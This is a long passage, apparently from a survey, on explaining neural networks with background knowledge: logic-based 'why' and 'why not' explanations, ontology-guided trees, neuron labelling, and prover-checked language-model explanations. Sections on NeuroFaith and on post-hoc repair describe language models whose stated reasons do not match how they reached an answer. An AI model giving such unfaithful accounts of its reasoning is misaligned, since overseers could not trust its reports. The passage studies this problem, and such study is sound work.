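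They also applied the method to an AI agent that operates a phone by clicking on the screen. After ordinary training, the agent clicked correctly in 84.6% of the test tasks. Editing the screenshots gave 86.2%, rewarding correct clicks gave 87.7%, and the attribution penalty gave 89.2%. These percentages would fit a test of 65 tasks, in which case each method got only one more task right than the one before it. Each result comes from a single training run.

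Chen and colleagues also evaluated the three networks on one of the datasets with two other kinds of attribution, to check that the attributions had not improved only by the measure used in training. In five of the six comparisons, the most important region overlapped the object more often than after ordinary training. The largest improvement was from 38% to 49% of images. They caution that such overlap does not prove that a network relies on the object. The higher accuracy does not prove it either, because the test images were ordinary photographs in which the background could still help. Showing the networks only the objects or only the backgrounds, as Dembinsky and colleagues did, would directly test whether they rely on the object.

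## Computing explanations that take the theory into account

Attribution penalties use expert knowledge to retrain a network. A program can also leave the network unchanged and use the theory K only to compute explanations. These explanations are logical claims about the network that a solver can check, such as "these feature values are enough to produce this output".

### "Why" and "why not"

An abductive explanation is an answer to the question "why this output?". Let f be the model, v the input and c the output f(v). A set S of features is sufficient if fixing their values also fixes the output:

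for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = c

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set with no feature to spare, so removing any one of them makes it insufficient. It need not be the smallest sufficient set. A contrastive explanation is an answer to "why not another output?". It is a set T of features, again with none to spare, such that changing only those features can change the output:

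there is an input x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside T, and f(x) ≠ c

To find an abductive explanation, a program starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time. Each time, a solver searches for a counterexample, which is an input that agrees with v on the remaining features but has a different output. If the solver finds none, the program drops the feature. The solver needs the model as a logical formula, but its answer covers every possible input rather than just a sample.

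*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) gives an example, based on census data, in which a model predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000. One man finished high school, works in sales, and is listed as "married" and "husband". The model predicts the higher income, and the only abductive explanation is "high school, sales, married, husband". The explanation must include "married" because an unmarried husband with the same education and job could get the other prediction.

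### Leaving out impossible inputs

Nobody is an unmarried husband, so the program should not have to consider one. With a theory, S has to fix the output only for inputs that satisfy K:

for every x that satisfies K: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = c

Likewise, the changed input in a contrastive explanation must satisfy K. If K includes the rule that husbands are married, the explanation for the man in sales becomes "high school, sales, husband".

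Contrastive explanations can become longer. Yu and colleagues describe a second model, a list of three rules that apply in order:

1. Anyone who is married earns at least $50,000.
2. Otherwise, a man who is not a husband earns less.
3. Everyone else earns at least $50,000.

Suppose K contains two rules, that husbands are married and that married men are husbands. The second rule applies to a separated man with the entry "not in family".

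| Question | Answers over all inputs | Answers over the inputs K allows |
|---|---|---|
| Why less than $50,000? | Male, separated and not in family | Male and separated; or male and not in family |
| What change would alter the prediction? | Sex; or marital status; or relationship | Sex; or marital status and relationship together |

Changing only his marital status would produce a married man who is not a husband, and changing only the relationship would produce a separated husband, both of which K excludes.

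Yu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. K can remove counterexamples but never add them, so every sufficient set stays sufficient, and some of its features may become unnecessary. The shortest "why" answer therefore never gets longer. A "why not" answer depends on finding an input with a different output, and K can remove those inputs too. Every "why not" answer under K therefore contains one that was valid without K, so the shortest one never gets shorter.

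Taking K into account can remove some "why not" answers without replacing them with longer ones. Suppose a model outputs whether a + b + c is odd or even, and K requires a = b. At (1, 1, 1), changing a or b alone would alter the output but violate K. Changing both together satisfies K but doesn't alter the output, so c is the only answer.

A "why" answer computed without K is therefore still true, though it may be longer than necessary, while a "why not" answer computed without K may require a change that nobody can make.

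### Rules from data

The rules can come from an expert or an ontology, but Yu and colleagues extract them from the training data. Their program deletes the column of labels and treats each remaining feature in turn as if it were the label. A solver then lists the short if-then rules that hold in every row. The program skips rules that are logically the same as each other, such as "a married man is a husband" and "a man who is not a husband is not married". It found about 2,000 rules per dataset on average and took less than 30 seconds for 59 of 62 datasets.

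These rules hold for every row in the training data but not necessarily for new ones. When Yu and colleagues tested them on held-out rows, the rules were about 99.1% accurate on average. With 2,000 rules of this accuracy, a new row would break about 18 of them on average. Yu and colleagues suggest discarding rules that do badly on held-out data.

A false rule in the theory can make an explanation false. Yu and colleagues describe a majority vote over three binary features, a, b and c, where the output is 1 if at least two of them are 1. For the input (1, 1, 0), the only abductive explanation over all inputs is "a = 1 and b = 1". Suppose the theory includes the rule that a and b are both 1 whenever c is 0. Then (1, 1, 0) is the only possible input with c = 0, so "c = 0" is a valid explanation for the output 1. If the input (1, 0, 0) occurs in practice, it violates the rule, and the explanation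 is false because the output is 0 even though c = 0.

| Reason for the output 1 | Sufficient over all inputs? | Sufficient under K? | Still true if (1, 0, 0) occurs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 and b = 1 | yes | yes, with a feature to spare | yes |
| a = 1 | no | yes | no |
| b = 1 | no | yes | yes |
| c = 0 | no | yes | no |

The model is the same throughout, so testing its accuracy would not reveal the problem. (A false theory does a different kind of damage during training, when it can change the model itself.)

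Yu and colleagues therefore report which rules an explanation relied on. Their procedure first checks whether the explanation is sufficient without K. If it is, the explanation relied on no rules. Otherwise, the procedure removes the rules one at a time and restores a rule only if the explanation fails without it. For "c = 0", the rules "if c = 0, then a = 1" and "if c = 0, then b = 1" remain. For "a = 1", only the second remains. An auditor can then search for real inputs that break the reported rules, which is much easier than checking all 2,000. If either of two rules would have been enough, the procedure reports only one of them, and which one depends on the order in which it tests them.

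### How much the explanations changed

In 2022, Yu and colleagues took 24 public datasets and divided the numerical features into four, five or six intervals, which gave 62 versions. On each version they trained decision lists, boosted trees (which add up the scores of many small decision trees) and binarized neural networks (whose weights and activations take only two values). Binarized networks are easy to translate into logic. The largest had hidden layers of 64, 32 and 24 units, which is tiny by today's standards.

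The table shows the average number of features in the smallest explanations for *adult*, the census dataset:

| Model | "Why", without K | "Why", with K | "Why not", without K | "Why not", with K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision list | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Boosted trees | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| Binarized network | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |

For the networks, using K shortened the reasons from 7.51 features to 3.00. The effect was weaker on some other datasets, such as one about lending, where the reasons for the boosted trees shrank only from 1.99 features to 1.80.

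Yu and colleagues also used the solver to evaluate SHAP, LIME and Anchor, three popular explanation methods. LIME and Anchor test a model on inputs similar to the one they are explaining. Yu and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if the features it listed in favour of the output were sufficient for that output. For the binarized networks, the share of correct SHAP explanations rose from 58.89% to 95.0% when the solver excluded inputs that violate K. LIME's share rose from 8.2% to 47.88%, and Anchor's from 6.57% to 70.1%.

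The figures were higher because the solver had fewer counterexamples to find, not because the explanation methods had improved, since none of them used K. The higher figures are fairer if the excluded inputs are impossible, but the rules came from the data, and some are probably false. Long explanations also pass this test easily, because a list of all the features is always sufficient. Most of the correct explanations contained features that the solver could remove.

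Exact reasoning becomes slow for larger networks. *FAME* (2026) instead computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs to test whether a set of features is sufficient for a prediction. A set that passes is sufficient, but it may contain more features than necessary because the bounds are loose. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) still describes the use of background knowledge as an extension of the standard definitions.

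### Valid reasons that the model does not use

Even if the theory is true, "c = 0" is a strange reason for the output 1, since c = 0 counts against that output. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call such reasons superfluous. In their example, a model uses only feature f₁ and outputs 1 if f₁ = 0. If f₂ can be 0 only when f₁ is 0, then "f₂ = 0" becomes a valid abductive explanation. Together with K, "f₂ = 0" entails the output, so it meets the stricter form of consistency, but it misrepresents which feature the model uses.

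Other reasons are redundant. Suppose a model accepts anyone who is a woman or is pregnant, and K includes the rule that only women can be pregnant. Then "pregnant" and "woman" are both valid reasons for accepting a pregnant woman, but "pregnant" is unnecessary because "woman" already covers everyone who is pregnant.

The number of these extra reasons can be huge. Suppose a model uses only the last of 21 features, and K makes that feature 1 exactly when at least ten of the other 20 are 1. If all the features are 1, any ten of those 20 are a valid reason, which gives 184,756 reasons in addition to the one the model uses.

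Cooper and Amgoud solve this by comparing coverage, the set of possible inputs a reason applies to. They discard a reason if another valid reason for the same output covers everything it covers and more. This leaves one reason out of the 184,757. In the majority vote, "c = 0" covers only (1, 1, 0), while "a = 1" also covers (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), so they discard the misleading "c = 0". They keep "a = 1", which is still false if the theory is wrong and (1, 0, 0) occurs.

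Comparing sets by coverage also makes the computation harder. A solver tests whether a set is sufficient by searching for one counterexample. Testing whether the set has the widest coverage requires ruling out every competing set, each of which may need its own search. Testing sufficiency is co-NP-complete, while testing for the widest coverage is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which most researchers believe to be harder.

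Cooper and Amgoud's faster alternative is to check reasons only against a sample of inputs. The time needed then grows only polynomially with the number of rows and features, and the model can be a black box, but explanations for different outputs may contradict each other. For example, if a sample contains a mouse and an eagle but no platypus, the explanations could be "it feeds its young milk, so it is a mammal" and "it lays eggs, so it is not a mammal", which both apply to a platypus. Cooper and Amgoud prove that this cannot happen when the reasons hold for all possible inputs. Only one of the definitions they compare has all seven properties they consider desirable. It checks reasons against all possible inputs, compares their coverage, and keeps one from each group of equivalent reasons.

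Finding the smallest explanation is hard even without K. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, cite earlier proofs that finding the smallest sufficient set of features is NP-hard for decision trees and harder still for neural networks. They also show that a program can explain a model's overall behaviour in polynomial time, even for a neural network, by finding a set of features that preserves the output with a given average probability over a fixed dataset, and from which no feature can be removed without falling below that probability. The same task is NP-hard for a single prediction.

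### Inputs without a sufficient explanation

In a table with a fixed number of columns, a sufficient explanation always exists, because the whole row is sufficient. A text or molecule may have none if an explanation has to be part of the input. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the one-word review "great". It is positive, but "not great" contains the same word and is negative, so even the whole first review is not sufficient for the label "positive".

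It can be proved that every input has a sufficient explanation exactly when no input contains another with a different label. Nine of the ten datasets of molecules, proteins and sentences tested had such pairs. In MUTAG, a dataset about which molecules cause mutations, 14% of the molecules are contained in a molecule with the other label. A model that predicts those labels correctly cannot have a sufficient explanation for every molecule, whatever method a designer uses. A true theory would not help, because both inputs in each pair are real and the theory has to allow them.

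Many evaluations use a weaker test, deleting parts of one input and checking whether the output stays the same. Some explanation always passes, but it may be uninformative. For example, if a model detects that a network of nodes contains no loops, a single node passes as an explanation, since deleting parts never creates a loop. Weinbauer and colleagues therefore recommend computing the best possible result on a dataset before judging an explanation method by its score.

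### Asking a surrogate tree

If a model is too complicated to translate into logic, a program can train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates its outputs. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that computes explanations from decision trees. Users write background knowledge as linear constraints, such as a minimum age or a limit on the sum of two payments, and can ask for the nearest input that satisfies them and produces a different output.

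Users can also leave some features open. In one example, a tree predicts that a cup of water is liquid if the room's temperature plus the warmth added by a heater is between 0 and 100 °C. If the user specifies only that the room is at −10 °C, the answer is that the water is liquid when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. The user can then add a constraint to this answer and ask again.

The answers are exact for the tree. If the tree is a surrogate, the answers hold for the original model only as far as the two models agree, as State and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers call this agreement fidelity and measure it as the percentage of inputs for which both models give the same output.

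### Explanations in the terms of an ontology

An ontology can also supply the terms for an explanation. *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies* (Sarker, Xie and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two rules that are identical except that one mentions oaks and the other maples. If the ontology classifies oaks and maples as trees, one rule about trees can replace both rules.

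Sarker and colleagues tested this idea on small groups of annotated photographs. A program searched an ontology for a description that fitted one group but not the other, and the results depended heavily on the ontology and the annotations. The description "contains no furniture" failed to separate warehouses from workrooms because the ontology did not classify shelves as furniture. Another description distinguished markets from the other scenes by the presence of a "sentient agent", even though one of the warehouse pictures showed a man driving a forklift, whom the annotators had not labelled. They used the dataset's own categories instead of a network's outputs, so the experiment did not test whether the descriptions fitted a network.

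*Trepan Reloaded*, which Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, present, does use a network. It extends Trepan, an older program that generates inputs, asks the network to label them, and builds a decision tree from the results. At each branch, Trepan chooses the feature that best separates the labels, as measured by information gain. *Trepan Reloaded* multiplies this gain by

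log(number of concepts under the feature) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)

The number of concepts under a feature includes the feature itself. The factor is close to 1 for very general concepts and smaller for specific ones. In an example ontology with 13 concepts, "loan applicant" has two concepts under it, counting itself, which gives a factor of 0.27. The factor is based on the idea that people understand general concepts more easily.

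If a feature isn't in the ontology, its gain becomes zero, so the tree can't use it, however much the network relies on it. The ontology for a loan dataset had no concepts for credit history or education, so the tree left out both. The tree split on gender first, partly because the ontology treated gender as a more general concept than being married or self-employed. Gender's position at the top of the tree therefore doesn't show that it mattered most to the network.

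Confalonieri and colleagues checked the trees by measuring their fidelity to the network:

| Dataset | Trepan | Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 92.73% | 92.63% |
| Heart disease | 89.23% | 88.17% |

The ontology therefore reduced fidelity only slightly, but the heart-disease trees' outputs differed from the network's in almost 12% of cases. Fidelity also compares only outputs, so if two features are correlated, a tree can match the network's outputs by using one feature when the network uses the other.

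Confalonieri and colleagues also tested the trees on 63 volunteers, who used them to classify cases and judged statements about them. With the ontology-based trees, the volunteers answered more accurately and faster, were more confident, and rated the trees easier to understand. These differences were statistically significant in an analysis that accounted for the trees' size and shape. The volunteers were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers, and 28 had a PhD. The study used only 12 trees, so some of the effect may come from those particular trees. An answer counted as correct if the volunteer had read the tree correctly, so the study is evidence that people can use these explanations but doesn't test whether the explanations are faithful.

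### Naming what a neuron responds to

Concept induction uses an ontology to label individual neurons in a network's hidden layers. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) treats each label as a hypothesis that further tests may reject. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, applied the method to a network that recognises ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. They labelled and tested 64 neurons as follows:

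1. For each neuron, they collected the images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum, and those that activated it to at most 20%.
2. A program searched a hierarchy of concepts for a description that fitted the first group but not the second. The images had annotations of the objects in them, which linked them to the hierarchy.
3. They searched the web for up to 100 new images of the suggested concept and showed the network 80% of them. They confirmed the label if at least 80% of these images activated the neuron.
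4. They used the remaining images to test whether the neuron responded more strongly to its own concept than to the concepts of other neurons.

The hierarchy comes from Wikipedia and has about two million classes, according to *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), an earlier study of the same method. Because the network had not seen the new images, they are a better test of the label than the images that suggested it.

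Sen Sarma and colleagues confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 neurons, and 29 of those also passed the statistical test. But many of the neurons responded to other things as well:

| Label | Images of the concept that activated the neuron | Other images that activated it |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 81% | 23% |
| Dishwasher | 96% | 25% |
| Snowy mountain (one of six such neurons) | 95% | 53% |
| Fence | 99% | 78% |
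| Cars (one of two such neurons) | 98% | 73% |

The "crosswalk" label is fairly informative, but when the "fence" neuron is active, the image may easily contain no fence. The "cars" neuron in the table failed the statistical test, although its label had counted as confirmed. Six neurons had the label "snowy mountain", which is also one of the ten scenes the network was trained to recognise, so those labels add little to an explanation of that output. The tests measure only what activates a neuron, not whether later layers use its activation to choose the scene.

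## Checking a language model's written explanations against a theory

The explanations so far have used forms that a program can read directly, such as concepts, feature values or scores. But a language model explains its answers in sentences, and a solver cannot compare a sentence with the theory K until something translates the sentence into K's symbols.

Translation errors can make a solver miss a contradiction or report one that isn't there. Suppose a language model describes a drive with "The signal was red, so the car drove on." This contradicts the driving rule, but if the translator introduces a new symbol for "red signal" instead of using K's "red light", the solver finds no contradiction, because K has no rule about red signals. If the translator instead turns "the brake lights ahead were red" into "red light", the solver reports a violation that the sentence did not contain.

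### Finding the missing step with a theorem prover

Quan and colleagues built the best-known system for checking such explanations, Explanation-Refiner. In *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024), they work with a premise, a hypothesis that should follow from it, and an explanation of why it follows. In one example, the premise is that a smiling woman is playing the violin, and the hypothesis is that a woman is playing an instrument. The explanation, "A violin is an instrument", becomes the axiom

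∀x: Violin(x) → Instrument(x)

An explanation is valid if the premise and the explanation together entail the hypothesis. This is the stricter form of consistency, except that the axioms come from the explanation rather than a separate theory.

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, improved the procedure. Their version works as follows:

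1. A language model identifies who does what to whom in each sentence, then translates the sentences into logic. The explanation supplies the axioms, while the premise and hypothesis form the theorem to prove.
2. The model checks words such as "all" and "some" against its general knowledge, to catch axioms like "all animals are mammals".
3. Isabelle, a program that checks formal proofs, reports syntax errors for the model to correct. It also tries to prove "false". If it succeeds, the axioms contain a contradiction from which anything would follow, and the model has to revise them.
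4. Automatic provers search for a proof of the theorem. If they find one, the program keeps only the sentences that the proof uses.
5. If they find none, the model sketches a proof in small steps and the provers try each step. The model receives the step that failed, revises the explanation, and starts again, for up to ten rounds.

They tested both versions on 100 examples from each of three datasets. The table shows the percentage of explanations that were valid before and after revision when DeepSeek-V3, a language model from late 2024, did the translating and revising:

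| Dataset | Sentences per explanation | 2024 procedure | 2025 procedure | Calls to the model, 2025 procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (everyday scenes) | 1 | 25% → 69% | 41% → 95% | 9.5 |
| QASC (science questions) | usually 2 | 4% → 38% | 17% → 90% | 20.2 |
| WorldTree (science questions) | 1 to 16 | 3% → 31% | 7% → 73% | 25.3 |

Feedback about which step failed matters most for long explanations. When GPT-4o was told only that the proof had failed, the final figure for WorldTree dropped from 56% to 17%.

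The starting figures are low partly because people wrote the original explanations for other people and left out steps that any reader would fill in. Many of the failures also came from the translation. In the 2024 experiments, Llama 2 repaired 7% of the e-SNLI explanations on its own and 65% when GPT-4 did the translating.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

A mistake in the translation is easier to miss when the proof succeeds, because a failed proof at least makes someone look at the translation. Quan and colleagues removed the check on "all" and "some" to see what it contributed. With DeepSeek-V3, the share of explanations that ended up valid hardly changed, at 96%, 93% and 70% on the three datasets. But people who read a sample of the translations found errors with "all" and "some" in 16%, 35% and 38% of them, 6 to 10 percentage points more than with the check. The prover can't detect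 these errors because an axiom that is too strong is still well-formed, and it often makes the proof easier.

Another of their examples shows how a repair could succeed for the wrong reason. The premise is that a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, the hypothesis is that there are people outside, and the explanation is "A man and woman are at the park." The proof fails because no axiom connects men and women with people, or being at a park with being outside. If the next round adds both axioms, the proof succeeds, but it doesn't need the premise. The original explanation was translated as "there exist a man and a woman who are at a park", with no link to the couple on the bench, and together with the new axioms this proves that there are people outside. The same explanation and axioms would prove the hypothesis even if the premise put the couple in a kitchen. A designer can catch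 this by rerunning the prover without the premise, which should make the proof fail.

To measure what the translation loses, Quan and colleagues turned the logic back into English with fixed rules and compared the result with the original sentences. The similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical, averaged 0.79 for e-SNLI, 0.78 for QASC and 0.60 for WorldTree. The 2024 procedure scored between 0.42 and 0.67. Newer language models probably translate better than those used in these experiments. The prover is not perfectly reliable in practice either. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026), which reuses the procedure, reports that the same theory can come out as valid in one run and invalid in another, and uses a majority vote to decide.

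The axioms also have to be true. In 2024, Quan and colleagues had people read the revised explanations, and about 2% of those for QASC contained a false statement, such as that all tetrapods have four limbs (snakes are tetrapods). A few others only repeated the premise and hypothesis. A statement like "If a woman is playing the violin, she is playing an instrument" passes any proof check but explains nothing. When a separate theory K exists, a designer can also require every general statement in the explanation to follow from K. For example, "a violin is an instrument" would follow from an ontology of musical instruments, but the claim about tetrapods would not follow from an ontology of animals that classified snakes correctly.

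### A valid argument that the answer did not depend on

Suppose a language model has to decide whether the violin premise supports the hypothesis about an instrument. It answers "yes" because both sentences contain "woman" and "playing", a habit that often gives the right answer. When asked for a reason, it writes "Violins are common in orchestras." The prover cannot infer "instrument" from "violin", so it returns that step to the model. The model changes its explanation to "A violin is an instrument", and the proof succeeds.

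The explanation is now valid, true and consistent with any sensible ontology, but the model produced the answer first, without relying on the explanation. Changing the premise to "A woman is playing chess" would show this, because the model would still answer "yes".

A proof check therefore shows that the translated conclusion follows from the translated premises and explanation. It does not show that the argument caused the answer, and a revision made after the answer cannot have caused it. In the experiments above, there was often no answer from the model to explain, because the hypotheses for the science questions came from the correct answers in the dataset. If the system instead takes its answer from the prover, as the car takes its action from the inference layer, the proof does determine the output, although the translation may still misrepresent the input.

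In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) measured how often a language model's explanation is a good argument but does not match the model's own processing. They used questions with two steps, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* came from. The link between the steps is Ingmar Bergman. After each answer, the model explained itself, and a second language model extracted the link that the explanation named. Bhan and colleagues then used a method that turns a network's internal activity into words to check whether that link appeared in the model's activity while it processed the question.

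The table covers only the questions that each model answered correctly. The last column is the difference between the other two, which is the smallest possible share of answers with a correct explanation but no trace of the correct link inside the model:

| Model | Explanation names the correct link | Correct link found inside the model | Correct explanation, link not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 58.0% | 48.3% | at least 9.7% |
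| Gemma 2, 9B | 74.0% | 58.5% | at least 15.5% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 77.8% | 64.9% | at least 12.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2% | 52.9% | at least 17.3% |

A prover with the right facts would accept all the explanations in the first column. It would also reject some explanations that were faithful by this measure. For the largest Gemma model, the link named in the explanation appeared inside the model for 68.8% of the correct answers, while the correct link appeared for 64.9%. So for at least 3.9% of these answers, the explanation named a wrong link that was present in the model.

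These figures are rough because the method can miss an existing link, and finding one does not prove that the model used it. The models are also small, and answered only 7% to 22% of the questions correctly. In a second experiment, on classifying news articles and legal texts, Bhan and colleagues erased concepts from the network's activity to see whether the prediction became less likely. When the prediction was correct, between 53% and 96% of the concepts named in the explanations had an effect, depending on the model and dataset.

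### Restricting explanations to a knowledge graph

Instead of repairing an explanation afterwards, a program can prevent the model from writing an unsupported one. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, do this for questions about the facts in a knowledge graph. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from a list of probabilities, and their program changes the list:

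1. It finds the things that the question mentions in the graph and collects every path of one or two facts that starts from them.
2. It writes the paths out as text and stores them in a tree, in which paths with the same beginning share a branch.
3. A small language model, trained to pick relevant paths, writes an explanation. At each token, the program sets the probability of every continuation that is not in the tree to zero.
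4. Once the path is complete, the restriction ends and the model writes a possible answer. It produces ten paths and answers in this way.
5. A larger language model reads all ten and gives the final answer.

With GPT-4o-mini as the larger model, the system found a correct answer to 92.2% of the questions in WebQSP, a standard collection, and 75.8% of those in CWQ, a harder one. The best earlier methods scored 90.7% and 69.5%. The path was in the graph for every correct answer.

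Luo and colleagues then removed the restriction. The share of correct answers on CWQ hardly changed, but only 48.1% of the correct answers came with a path that existed in the graph. When asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from, the unrestricted model wrote that he was born in Tampa and then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama". The restricted model gave Mobile in both the path and the answer.

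The restriction clearly improved the explanation in this case, but it is less clear that the answer now depended on the explanation. The model had given the right answer after a false path, so it could presumably do the same after a true path without using it. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, also notes that the restriction covers the path but not the steps that produce and combine the answers. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes a score that, unlike accuracy, distinguishes between answers derived fully from the graph, partly from the graph, and only from the model's memory.

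A path that exists in the knowledge graph may also fail to entail the answer. Asked who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is, the system gave a path from Ferguson to one of his children and from the child to the other parent. The answer is right, but it does not follow from the path, because a child's parents need not be married. A designer who wants entailment has to add inference rules, which a plain knowledge graph lacks.

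A hard restriction also causes problems when the graph is missing facts. If the graph did not include Russell's birthplace, the restricted model would have to write some other path about him, however irrelevant. Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, compare this with a softer method that penalizes unsupported paths, making them less probable without excluding them, so an answer that the graph neither supports nor contradicts remains possible. In their theoretical analysis, the hard restriction is the limit of the soft one as the penalty grows without bound. This is the same choice as the one between soft and hard constraints in training, and a hard restriction makes sense only if the graph is close to complete for the questions that people will ask.

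### Training answers to agree with one another

A user who doubts an explanation can ask follow-up questions, but the answers are often inconsistent. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) reports that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether an albatross is not an organism.

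The remedy is to fine-tune the model, or train it further on a small amount of data. For each rule, the program asks the model about every fact in the rule and records the probability of "yes". It then calculates the semantic loss from these probabilities and adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. Compiling a rule and computing its loss takes about 2.5 milliseconds. Once fine-tuned, the model needs no solver.

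As with red lights, training can satisfy a rule such as "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal" by making the model doubt that a daffodil is a flower. Calanzone and colleagues also use a version that takes the first fact from a database, so the model satisfies the rule only by answering "yes" to both questions. If the model gives the two facts probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, the probability of answering "yes" to both is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and training has to raise both facts' probabilities.

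They report that the fine-tuned models were more consistent than models that rely on an external solver to correct their answers. The fine-tuned models were also more consistent and more accurate than models trained on the known facts alone, when there were few such facts to learn from. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), gives one reason for the second result. About 90% of the statements in the training data were false, so ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to call almost everything false. A model that calls everything false also satisfies if-then rules, so consistency scores on these rules should be read alongside accuracy scores.

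Calanzone and colleagues also want the model to extend what it learns to similar things, for example from "an albatross can fly" to "a cockerel can fly". In the same way, it could learn that ostriches can fly, unless the theory lists the exceptions.

Newer models still contradict themselves. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) presents 350 groups of questions that ask the same thing in different ways. Without examples to follow, GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86% of the groups about simple propositional logic and 84% of those about fallacies with "if", but on 50% of those with nested negations. Letting the model reason before answering helped mainly with the negations and fallacies, but introduced a new kind of error with words such as "all" and "some".

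A program can also enforce agreement between a language model's answers without training the model. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) describes a program that asks the model whether a statement and its negation are each true, false or unknown. If one is true, the other must be false. If the answers conflict, the program asks further questions to settle them. This improved both language models tested, mostly by replacing "unknown" with a definite answer, which is a risk when the facts leave the matter open. The check also misses errors that are consistent with each other, so a model would pass if it called an albatross a virus and denied that it is not a virus. Agreement between answers is also weak evidence about how the model reached them.

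### Putting an ontology in the prompt

The simplest way to give a language model a theory is to include it in the prompt, the text the model reads before answering. *Ontology-Guided Neuro-Symbolic Inference* (2026) tests this with OpenMath, a standard vocabulary of mathematical symbols and their meanings. For each problem, a program retrieves entries that seem relevant, scores them for relevance, and adds those above a threshold to the prompt.

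The entries helped when they were relevant to the problem. With a low threshold, general-purpose models did worse than without the ontology, because the prompt filled up with irrelevant symbols. With a very high threshold, the program found entries mainly for problems that the models could already solve, so there was little to gain. Results improved on types of problem that OpenMath covers well and got worse on those it covers poorly. Models with fewer than about seven billion weights had difficulty using the entries at all when they gave a single answer. The results also depended on how the model produced its answer. On precalculus problems, the ontology helped Gemma 2 9B when it wrote one solution but hurt it when it wrote several and chose the best.

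All the entries were presumably correct, so even a true theory can make a model perform worse if the wrong part of it is included in the prompt. A designer should measure performance with and without the ontology for each type of problem, since an average could hide the losses. This method does not force the model to use the entries in its prompt, so an explanation may cite an entry that the model did not use.

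### Training on explanations from a decision tree

In *ReSS*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2026) also tried supplying the theory in the prompt, but training the model on it worked better. Their theory is a decision tree that a program learns from a table of data, such as patients' ages and blood pressures. To make a prediction for a patient, the tree applies a short series of tests, such as "age above 26.5" and "body mass index above 9.625".

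ReSS turns these paths into training data. It keeps only the cases the tree predicts correctly, and gives GPT-4.1 the patient's data, the correct label and the path. GPT-4.1 writes an explanation that follows the path and adds medical or financial background. Yi and colleagues then fine-tuned a small language model, with three billion weights, to write such an explanation before its prediction. They created extra examples by changing patients' values without changing the path.

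The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. The third column is for the same small model trained on explanations that GPT-4.1 wrote without seeing a path, and the last two are for GPT-4.1 itself, without further training:

| Dataset | Decision tree | Trained without paths | ReSS | GPT-4.1, reasoning | GPT-4.1, given the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home loans | 78.5 | 78.0 | 82.8 | 80.6 | 80.1 |
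| Diabetes | 76.6 | 77.1 | 85.7 | 77.5 | 74.9 |
| Credit risk | 72.4 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 57.3 | 60.3 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.1 | 62.1 | 70.2 |
| Credit default | 77.5 | 77.1 | 80.1 | 71.8 | 72.0 |

ReSS did best on all five datasets, but the test sets for the first three had only 62 to 100 cases each. Yi and colleagues drew these test sets three times. Giving GPT-4.1 the path clearly improved its accuracy on the Alzheimer's disease dataset but reduced it on two of the others.

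The background knowledge accounts for most of ReSS's advantage over the tree. When Yi and colleagues replaced the names of the features with labels such as "Feature A", the trained model did only about as well as the tree. But this knowledge also complicates the explanations. On the diabetes data, ReSS was right nine percentage points more often than the tree, so it must have disagreed with the tree about at least 9% of the patients, and its explanations for those patients cannot be the tree's reasoning. The model may also invent background knowledge to justify a test. For example, hardly anyone has a body mass index below 9.6, so a test for this probably separates real measurements from missing ones recorded as zero, and a medical reason for it would be plausible but wrong.

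Yi and colleagues first checked the explanations for errors about the input. No explanation mentioned a nonexistent feature or gave a wrong value, and fewer than 2% of the steps contained a wrong comparison, such as calling 24 greater than 26.5.

They then replaced between one and four features with "unknown" and had the model explain and predict again. Hiding features that the explanation had not mentioned made little difference on any dataset, but hiding those it had mentioned reduced accuracy substantially, and more so with each additional feature. The model trained without paths did much worse on this second test, perhaps because its explanations tend to mention every feature, including those that don't matter.

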